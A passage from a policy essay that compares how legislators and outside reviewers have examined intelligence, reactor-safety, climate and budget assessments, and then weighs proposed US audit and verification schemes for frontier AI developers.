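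The CIA and FBI also judged with high confidence, and the NSA with moderate confidence, that the Russian government had "aspired" to help Trump win when possible. Unlike the 2002 paper on Iraq, the public version gave the same conclusions as the classified one and identified the agency that was less sure.

Two congressional committees reviewed the assessment. In March 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee accepted most of it but found that the judgements about Putin's strategic intentions did not meet proper analytic standards. The committee's Democrats rejected that finding. In April 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee, also chaired by a Republican, found with support from both parties that the assessment was coherent and well constructed. The committee found no political pressure on the analysts and thought the agencies' different confidence levels were justified.

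The committees applied much the same standards to the same document. Those standards do not specify how much evidence high confidence requires, so two careful readers can disagree. They can also disagree for political reasons, which is why the Senate committee's conclusion deserves some extra weight. The committee's Republican members endorsed a finding that was awkward for a president of their own party.

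In July 2025 the CIA published an internal review that John Ratcliffe, its director under Trump, had ordered. The reviewers found that the CIA's drafters had less than a week to write and that agency heads were unusually involved. Two senior CIA officials responsible for Russia had argued against including the "aspired" judgement. The reviewers thought that judgement deserved only moderate confidence, as the NSA had said in 2017. They did not reject the finding that Russia had interfered.

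Later that month Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released a 2020 report by the House committee's Republican staff. The staff claimed that the "aspired" judgement rested largely on an unclear fragment of a sentence in one intelligence report, and that the judgement's authors had disregarded contrary evidence. Gabbard went much further and accused Obama's officials of a "treasonous conspiracy". She cited documents in which analysts had doubted that Russia would change votes by cyberattack.

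Obama's spokesman replied that nothing in the documents undercut the conclusion that Russia had tried to influence the election but had not manipulated any votes. He was right that the documents and that conclusion are compatible, since the 2017 assessment never said that Russia had altered the count. Democrats also pointed to the Senate committee's review.

But the documents do seem to weaken one of the Senate's findings. The committee had concluded that the authors did not use the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump, to support their judgements. According to both 2025 releases, the classified text referred to a summary of the dossier among the points supporting the "aspired" judgement. The Senate committee may have overlooked this reference or thought it unimportant.

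Later evidence has strongly supported the broad finding. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Russian military officers with hacking Democratic organisations, and in 2019 the special counsel, Robert Mueller, concluded that Russia had interfered in a "sweeping and systematic" way. Putin said in 2018 that he had wanted Trump to win, which is evidence of his preference but does not show what he ordered or why. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether one judgement deserved high or moderate confidence, and it may never be resolved.

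### Team B

The executive branch has also brought in critics. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let teams of outsiders write rival analyses of Soviet forces from the same secret information the CIA's analysts had used. The teams' supporters complained, fairly, that estimates in the 1960s had predicted too few Soviet missiles. The best-known team, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the agencies had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions.

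Many of the team's specific claims were wrong. The team suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had. When the team found no evidence of a new kind of submarine detector, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that people with one point of view had dominated the team.

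The official estimate for 1976 was more pessimistic about Soviet aims than earlier ones, though analysts were already moving toward that view. A CIA review in 1989 found that estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly overstated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. The errors began two years before Team B, so it can't have caused all of them.

### What do the cases have in common?

Reviewers were best at finding faults they could check without knowing whether the estimate was right. GAO found too much certainty in a forecast that came true, and the Senate found the same fault in one that proved false. Finding such faults helps readers judge how far to trust a conclusion, but it does not show in which direction the conclusion might be wrong. In 1996, for example, readers would have been mistaken to assume that the estimate GAO criticized was too reassuring just because it was badly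 argued.

Reviewers who proposed new conclusions did worse. Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission both had excellent access to classified intelligence, and both exaggerated how quickly a threat would grow. Exaggerating carried little risk for them, because the public usually blames analysts more for missing a surprise attack than for predicting a missile that never appears.

Pressure during or between drafts is harder to prove than a fault in the text. The agencies deny bending to pressure in 1999, and the committees found no coercion over Iraq or Russia. If pressure had an effect in these cases, it seems mostly to have made conclusions more alarming or more confident, but it can also make them more reassuring. In 1967 the CIA accepted lower figures for enemy strength in Vietnam after American commanders resisted its higher ones, and a few months later the enemy launched the Tet offensive.

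These few cases show that such things can happen, but not how often. The agencies have written many estimates, and people remember these because they led to a war, a large weapons programme or a fight over a president's legitimacy. Congress may have improved some estimate that nobody has studied. The cases are also not independent, since Paul Wolfowitz served on both Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission. A better test would take a random sample of old estimates and compare the accuracy of those that legislators reviewed with the accuracy of those they did not. That would require governments to declassify accurate estimates as well as the famous failures.

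## What happened when politicians reviewed scientific and technical assessments?

Politicians have also reviewed assessments of nuclear reactors, new technologies, the climate and the federal budget. In each case scientists or analysts wrote the technical text, and politicians asked for the review, chose the questions or approved a summary. Several of these arrangements exposed overconfidence or kept politicians from rewriting the science. There is much less evidence that the arrangements made the conclusions more accurate, partly because only the budget forecasters regularly publish their errors.

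### Reactor safety

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began to study how likely a serious reactor accident was. It wanted a basis for advising Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much nuclear operators must pay after an accident. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had differed widely. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that one official, Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study, known as WASH-1400.

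No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so Rasmussen's team had no accidents to count. They calculated the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, using event trees to trace what could follow a fault, such as a broken pipe, and fault trees to trace a failure back to its possible causes.

Suppose a reactor has two pumps and needs only one, and each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts to start. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in a million attempts. But if a fire or a manufacturing fault also disables both pumps once in 100,000 attempts, a double failure becomes about eleven times as likely. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common cause failures, and their probability is hard to estimate because they are rare.

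The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, published the final *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC called the study "soundly based and impressive" and estimated a one in five billion chance per year that someone living near a plant would be fatally injured in a reactor accident.

Morris Udall, the Democratic chairman of the House Interior Committee, held hearings in 1976. He thought the study's summary made the findings look too certain and complete, so in March 1977 he asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to have a group that included outside critics write a new one. The NRC refused because a new summary would not change the study's original conclusions, but it offered an independent review. Udall accepted and insisted that the reviewers explain what the study did and did not show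 about reactor safety.

The review was probably better than the new summary Udall had requested. A new summary could have described the uncertainty more honestly, but the reviewers could also examine the underlying calculations.

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the seven-member panel, which included critics and defenders of the study and people who had taken no position. After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it greatly understated the margins of error. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

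The panel found that Rasmussen's team had overstated the risk from reactors by giving no credit to operators who improvise during an accident, but may have understated it in its treatment of common cause failures. To estimate the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency, the team had taken the geometric mean of two figures a million times apart, which gave a result that differed from each by a factor of a thousand. The panel called this practice "most deplorable" because the lower figure had no relevance to the problem.

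Lewis and colleagues also found that the study sometimes ignored or evaded good criticism, and that the text was so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. They thought the Executive Summary, by far the most widely read part, described the study poorly and played down the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty. But they supported the basic method and recommended that the NRC use it more widely where there was enough data.

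The panel could have been more independent. Before it finished, one member, Robert Budnitz, accepted a job as deputy to Saul Levine, who had played a central part in preparing WASH-1400. Lewis kept Budnitz on the panel, arguing that he was honest and that a rule against all such ties would exclude everyone with experience. The panel's severe findings suggest that the appointment did little harm, but people looking for experienced AI reviewers will also have trouble finding any without such ties.

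On 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted the findings. Its chairman sent Udall and two other committee chairmen a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. The NRC told its staff to send the review to every known recipient of WASH-1400 and to check whether past licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers. It still supported the method, and told one correspondent that it had not withdrawn support for WASH-1400 itself, according to an NRC catalogue entry.

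Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misunderstood the problem reduced the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous September that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings. Their review had therefore drawn attention to the relevant risks, but they had no power to make the NRC act in time.

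The accident is some evidence that the study's central estimate, about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, was too low. At that rate, the roughly 300 reactor-years of commercial experience that Lewis and colleagues counted for the largest reactors would give only about a 1.5% chance of a core melt. But the accident was a partial melt at a plant whose design differed from the two Rasmussen's team had analysed, and one event is not enough to establish a probability. The electricity industry's research institute thought the study's numbers were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by less than a factor of four, according to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*.

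### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, set OTA's policies. Committee chairs, the board or OTA's director could request a full assessment. The board decided which assessments went ahead and approved the finished reports before release.

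Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were responsible for the text of its assessments. They could describe policy options but did not recommend one. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year helped them by joining panels and workshops, according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*.

Warner (1984), a critic, gives the most detailed account of the review process in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people usually met three times during a project, and as many as 75 to 100 outsiders might comment on the draft. Staff members decided which comments to accept, but had to send the director a memo listing the main criticisms and how they had responded. The board received the memo with the final draft and usually took about two weeks to approve the report.

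The memo made it harder for the authors to ignore critics, as some of the WASH-1400 team had done. The board itself seems to have provided little oversight. Warner writes that it rarely questioned proposals for new studies at length and that its meetings averaged less than an hour, because staff had usually settled disagreements beforehand. OTA's employees also suggested studies to committees, which would then formally "request" them. Legislators therefore had less control over what OTA studied than the rules implied.

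OTA's best-known dispute began with a paper that the board had not approved. In 1983 the office hired the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shield the United States from nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan had set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop such a shield. Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* was a background paper, so it did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, and the director could spend up to $30,000 without asking the board.

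Carter concluded in an April 1984 OTA paper that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect missile defence was too remote to guide national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, alleging many errors. OTA's director asked three experts to review it, and they praised it and advised him not to withdraw it. Warner considered the three unsympathetic to missile defence. He also argued that Carter had revealed sensitive information, because no one at the Pentagon or the Energy Department had formally cleared the paper. A Pentagon inquiry found that none of its own staff was deliberately at fault, and OTA and the Pentagon began drafting a standard clearance procedure.

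Two congressional committees had requested the full study of missile defence that followed in 1985. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it showed that the programme could make the world less stable. A Pentagon spokesman disagreed before seeing the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*. In 1988, after another two years of work, OTA concluded that a defence system would have a good chance of failing catastrophically the first time anyone needed it. OTA had to submit that report to the Pentagon for security clearance before releasing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*. The Pentagon ran the programme, so it could influence how much of the criticism the public read.

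OTA's doubts have held up fairly well, since nobody has built the shield that Reagan described. But the government ended the programme in 1993 without testing a full system, so the absence of a shield is weaker evidence than a failed test would have been.

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the following year. They argued mainly that other bodies, such as the Congressional Research Service and GAO, could do the same work. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, conceded that OTA had "done a good job". Critics also complained that its reports could take 18 months or more and arrive after Congress had decided. A proposal to keep a smaller version within the Congressional Research Service, for $15 million a year instead of $22 million, failed. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own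 *The OTA Legacy*.

The missile reports may have contributed to OTA's loss of funding. Senator Jesse Helms had said in 1988 that OTA was "obsessed" with discrediting Reagan's missile defense plan, and many Republicans considered the office biased. But by 1995 the dispute was years old, and the new Republican majority was cutting costs throughout Congress. OTA was an easy target because it was small and its studies were slow. Its board had equal numbers from each party, which had helped protect its reports from partisan editing but did not save its funding.

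### Climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives politicians more power over wording than OTA's board usually exercised. Scientists write long technical chapters, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. The authors must consider each comment, but they decide what to change. Government delegates then meet the authors to approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, and every government present has to agree. The authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments formally accept the chapters without editing them, although the authors sometimes adjust a chapter afterwards to match the approved summary.

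In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of the summaries with the approved versions. Government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. They followed one summary through every stage and found that its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to written comments. These changes mainly improved clarity and scientific rigour. At the meeting, delegates put more emphasis on policy relevance, fuller examples and finer distinctions in expert judgement.

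This suggests that governments can improve a summary, partly because they know what other officials will misunderstand. However, Mach and two of her co-authors had helped to run the part of the IPCC whose summary they studied. They also measured changes to the text, not whether those changes made it more accurate.

Mach and colleagues found that summaries shrank when delegates could not agree on politically sensitive material. The clearest example is from April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on how to reduce emissions. Several countries objected to figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions rising quickly in some middle-income groups. The figures could have affected arguments about who should cut emissions, and delegates removed them. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international agreements, wrote that governments also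 cut almost 75% of the text in his part of the summary, because each government deleted whatever made it uncomfortable.

The material that governments deleted from the summary remained in the longer technical documents, so only people who read no further than the summary would miss it. Kari De Pryck's *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021) follows another IPCC summary from 2014 through its approval, and likewise treats the final agreement as something that authors and delegates had to negotiate. Readers can therefore have some confidence in the contents of an approved summary, but should be wary of drawing conclusions from omissions.

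A well-known IPCC error appeared in a 2007 chapter, a part of the report that governments do not approve line by line. The chapter claimed that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035, which had no sound scientific basis. During the review, Japan's government asked the authors how certain the claim was, but they did not correct it. Government reviewers can evidently spot a weak claim, but in this case the authors were free to overrule them, and the mistake remained.

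The underlying climate projections have a good record. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 temperature projections from models published between 1970 and 2007, including those featured in early IPCC reports. After adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences, they found that 14 matched the warming that followed. But scientists made these projections before any delegate debated a summary, so the result cannot show whether political approval helps or harms accuracy.

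### The international reports on AI

People often compare two newer projects with the IPCC, but neither has the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments. One is the International AI Safety Report, which began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content, so governments can argue for a change but cannot insist on one.

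The International AI Safety Report doesn't need every government's agreement, so its writers can work more quickly than the IPCC. They published their first full report in January 2025, two shorter updates that autumn and a second full report in February 2026. But a government that has never approved the text can more easily ignore it. Britain's government provides the secretariat, which gives it some influence over planning and resources, but it cannot dictate the findings.

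The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce an annual summary report that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI. Governments can discuss its findings at a UN meeting on AI governance, but the founding resolution gives them no power to approve the text.

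Governments have more influence over who writes the UN panel's reports. The secretary-general proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Because governments cannot delete findings they dislike, they may try to keep out people likely to write them. Congressional leaders nominated the Rumsfeld Commission's members, which raised a similar concern. It is too early to tell whether the appointment process has biased the UN panel's conclusions, or whether either group's forecasts are accurate.

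### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has done the most to measure its own accuracy. Congress created it in 1974 to provide forecasts and cost estimates independent of the president's. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint its director for a four-year term, and either chamber can remove the director by resolution. Legislators do not approve the office's figures, and its staff do not recommend policies.

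CBO's main budget forecast, the baseline, assumes that current laws on taxes and spending will generally stay in place. CBO's economists first forecast growth, inflation and interest rates, and other analysts then estimate what the government will collect and spend. They aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Outside economists review the economic forecast before publication.

CBO later compares its forecasts with what happened, and tries to remove the effect of laws passed in the meantime. It uses several measures of error because each can miss a different problem. If forecasts of economic growth are three percentage points too high one year and three too low the next, the average error is zero. CBO therefore also reports the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which is three points in this example.

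CBO's economic forecasts have been about as accurate over the years as those of the president's staff and the average private forecast. All three tend to miss the same turning points. In early 2021, for example, CBO expected inflation of around 2% in 2022, but consumer prices rose by 8%.

CBO's budget forecasts can also be far off. In May 2022, it projected a deficit of about $1.0 trillion for fiscal 2023, but the actual deficit was $1.7 trillion, mostly because tax revenue was much lower than expected. In January 2025, it projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal 2025, and the actual deficit was $1.8 trillion, but this forecast was much easier because more than a quarter of the fiscal year had already passed.

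CBO's estimates of what a particular bill will cost are harder to check than its projections of the overall budget, because Congress often changes the law again and nobody can observe what would have happened without the bill. CBO's record on the overall budget therefore may not show how reliable its estimate for a new programme is.

Politicians have also influenced how people read CBO's figures without editing them. In 2025, CBO estimated that a large Republican tax and spending bill would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans preferred a comparison that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue anyway, which made extending them appear free and showed the bill slightly reducing deficits. CBO calculated the results both ways, so readers could see that the difference came from the choice of comparison.

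Members of Congress have attacked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) almost as fiercely as they attacked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2017 some House Republicans tried to abolish the CBO division that estimates the cost of bills, but the House rejected the proposal by a wide margin. CBO is probably better protected than OTA was because Congress needs CBO's figures to apply its own budget rules, whereas legislators could ignore an OTA report without holding up a bill.

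### Who writes, who approves and who keeps score

| Arrangement | Who writes the text | What politicians control | Does anyone score the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis review | Outside scientists | Udall prompted the review | No, the panel checked the methods |
| OTA | Professional staff | Which studies went ahead and the release of full reports | Not systematically |
| IPCC | Scientists | Every line of the summary | Researchers have scored its temperature projections |
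| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Nominations to an advisory panel | Not yet |
| UN panel on AI | Appointed experts | Appointments | Not yet |
| CBO | Professional staff | The director's appointment | Yes, CBO does |

Leaving the writing to specialists seems to prevent politicians from changing technical findings, which is the crudest kind of interference. But specialists can also protect their own mistakes, as happened with WASH-1400 and the IPCC's glacier chapter. Reviewers need the right to see how specialists answered criticism. OTA's memo of objections and replies was an easy way to provide this, and it would have been even more useful if outsiders could have read it.

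The effect of political review also depends on which part politicians may approve. Delegates to the IPCC can make a summary vaguer or remove an awkward figure, but anyone can compare the summary with the underlying chapters, which the delegates did not edit. The same power would be much more dangerous if there were no public technical version, because readers could not tell what had been removed. Letting politicians choose the questions or the members avoids this problem, but can bias the assessment before anyone starts writing.

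Scoring is the only one of these features that directly measures accuracy. CBO can score its forecasts regularly because every fiscal year produces a result, whereas it might have taken centuries for enough core melts to occur to score WASH-1400's estimate of their frequency. Its estimates of how often individual pumps and valves failed could still have been scored. Scoring doesn't guarantee good forecasts, and CBO still missed the inflation of 2022. But scores let a legislator see how large such errors usually are before relying on the next forecast.

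## Which outside bodies other than legislatures could do the reviewing?

Private auditors or federal agencies could review AI assessments, and several American bills and laws would have them do it. Either would probably know more about AI than most legislators. But auditors often depend on the companies they review, agencies answer to the president, and both would have few experienced reviewers to hire. Evidence from another industry suggests that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can badly distort the findings, yet most current proposals allow it.

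The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill that would make the largest developers hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. Two other bills would have a federal agency test models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938 in 2025, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

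| Proposal | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | The developer | The records, staff and systems the audit reasonably needs | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | The developer, from among licensed IVOs | The same, including evidence about internal use of models | Recommended corrections, and possibly an emergency order |
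| S. 2938 | The federal government | Code, training data and model weights on request | Advice to the developer and to Congress |
| American AI Security Act | The federal government | The model, its training, its safety tests and the release plan | The developer generally has to make changes before release |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses, and payment varies | Roughly what an employee can see | The developer decides |

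### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as large if, over three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

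Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Only very large developers would need an IVO, so the bill spares small firms its most expensive duty. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model could fall below the computing threshold if training becomes much more efficient.

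The annual auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, which a company with a weak framework could do easily. The IVO, by contrast, has to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, that means they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

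That is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much medical progress, for example, would justify a 1% chance of a disaster. The bill leaves this decision largely to IVOs and the Commerce officials who regulate them, not to Congress.

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not persuade it to soften the text before officials had read it. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to issue a new report. By comparison, METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report appeared a month after the report. But the bill does not make a developer wait for an IVO's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous model could be on sale for months before a routine report covered it.

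A developer that denied an IVO access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendations, although the department could require some corrections by regulation. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days and later for renewable periods of 90 days. Four congressional committees would receive each order within three days, along with any technical assessment it was based on.

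The public would see only a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report, which the developer would publish within 30 days. The developer could redact only what it reasonably needed to protect, such as trade secrets or public safety, and would have to explain each redaction. Commerce officials could read the full report and decide whether a redaction went too far. The bill does not send the full reports to Congress, so committees would have to ask for them.

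GAO would instead give Congress a yearly study of the IVO market. It would count the licensed IVOs and examine whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones from entering, and how independent they were of the AI industry. The bill does not require GAO to check whether the IVOs' earlier findings had proved correct.

### Losing a licence

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. The department would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had failed to carry out.

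Under this rule, a verifier that passes unsafe models is supposed to lose its business, so its past accuracy matters. The rule is especially important because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

But the rule penalizes misses and not false alarms, so an IVO worried about penalties could protect itself by recommending every correction it could think of. The developer, which chooses the IVO, would prefer a lenient one. These opposing pressures are unlikely to cancel out.

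Catastrophes are also too rare to reveal much about a verifier. Suppose two IVOs each oversee five developers for ten years. Each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year under the careful IVO, and a 1 in 100 chance under the careless one. The careful IVO has about a 95% chance of finishing the decade without a catastrophe, but the careless one still has about a 61% chance, despite letting through ten times as much risk. If officials treated a catastrophe as proof of poor work, the careful IVO could also lose its licence through bad luck.

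The department could act before a disaster, because the legal test is whether protection was adequate. It could order another assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. These checks would produce evidence much faster than waiting for a disaster, but the people doing them would have to be at least as good as the original reviewers. The Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would also choose the official who grants and revokes licences. An administration that disliked a strict IVO could look for reasons to call its methods obsolete.

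### Will the bill pass?

Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone part of their broader Great American AI Act. In mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the parts of the package could be combined for a vote in December.

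The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Keith (2026) explains in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is then in line to chair the committee. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the broader draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan could help revive the plan for IVOs, but a Democratic version would probably differ.

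One obstacle is that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Saxena reports. This would save developers from meeting several sets of rules, but states could not make up for a federal department that was lax or short of staff.

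### Review by a federal agency

S. 2938 would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose national laboratories already employ nuclear weapons scientists and run classified computers. The bill would prohibit developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would test models, partly in secret, and give each developer a report. Within about a year, it would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, and update it annually.

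The bill requires developers to take the tests but not to pass them. Congress would learn the results and could then decide what to forbid. This division of work makes sense, because scientists would do the measuring and legislators would decide how much risk to accept. But Congress might take years to act on a dangerous result, and the programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

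Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, is stricter. The NSA would have 30 days to examine whether a model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer told CBS News that the government "should be the one testing it" (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*).

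He objects to relying on outside testers because they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is right that some questions require clearances. A private auditor may be able to measure how well a model writes malicious code but may not know which weaknesses foreign spies are already trying to exploit. His point about capacity seems weaker, because the government is also short of testers. The bill would require a new review after every substantial modification, and developers update their models often.

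The bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. This rule prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing, and it limits the harm that a long wait would do to a small firm. But the least examined models could reach the public when the NSA is busiest. Models that the NSA had not finished testing would be on sale alongside those it had approved, and buyers might not know which were which.

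The best argument for this approach is that neither agency would depend on a developer for its income, but both would depend on the president. The White House had reportedly already removed a director of CAISI, and the administration had stopped the centre's publications. A president who wanted a model released, or wanted to punish its developer, would have more to gain from influencing a compulsory review than a voluntary one.

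### State audits and embedded evaluators

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit covering catastrophic risks from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The law's main advantage is that developers cannot refuse the audit. But the law does not name a body to decide which auditors qualify, so the quality of the audits may vary a lot.

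In September, California took roughly the opposite approach to Illinois, which will require developers to hire reviewers but will have no list of approved ones. California's SB 813 lets a state agency designate IVOs that have shown expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Connecticut is trying to persuade companies to volunteer for verification. Its pilot scheme will approve up to five IVOs, and companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This encourages companies to seek verification, but also to choose the IVO most likely to pass their systems.

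The promise in September's White House accord to use independent auditors also relies on goodwill, and Kalkar and colleagues consider the accord a form of self-regulation that could devalue independent verification. A weak audit could be worse than none if it convinced the public that a proper check had been done.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more demanding offer earlier that month. He promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment, according to Associated Press text in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Evaluators who work in the building are likely to see more than a visiting auditor or legislator, because they can question engineers while a model is still being trained and may hear about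 problems that never appear in a report.

However, the company invited her and could ask her to leave. Kalkar and colleagues write that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of these arrangements. Some contracts offer a little protection. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, for example, says that OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Evaluators also have no power to stop a release, even if they can publish everything they find.

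All of these arrangements will compete for the same small pool of qualified evaluators. It overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and many people in both groups know each other socially and think alike about the dangers of AI. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. Kalkar and colleagues want governments to pay for training and certification, which seems sensible but will take years. They also want IVOs to examine everyday harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants, as well as catastrophes. That would serve more people but spread the available experts more thinly. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from a larger market.

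### How deep would each review go?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions.

At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system and mostly believes what the company says about itself. She could find an obvious dangerous capability, but not one that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. At the next level, she spends months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. This should expose sloppy work and selective reporting of good results. She would still probably miss a secret training run, because she assumes the company is not deliberately deceiving her.

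An auditor at the third level watches the company for years, can examine anything, and must be paid by someone else. The highest level adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections meant to catch a determined cheat, and might be needed to verify a treaty between the United States and China. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the lowest level was achievable, the second would be within months, and the two highest might become possible in 2027 with enough investment.

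Most of the proposals seem to fall in the lower half of this scale. An IVO would have the access and time for the second level. Its continuing presence resembles the third, but it would not qualify because the developer would pay it. The NSA's 30 to 60 days fit the lowest level, although its secret intelligence and access to training information could take it somewhat further. The level of an Illinois audit will depend on how much the auditor insists on seeing. Embedded evaluators might come close to the third level of access, but only if "employee-like" means the access of a senior employee, since most staff at a large company cannot see everything.

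So none of these reviewers could be relied on to catch a developer determined to lie. They would be much better at catching honest mistakes and carelessness, which may be more common and which account for most of the documented errors in past AI assessments.

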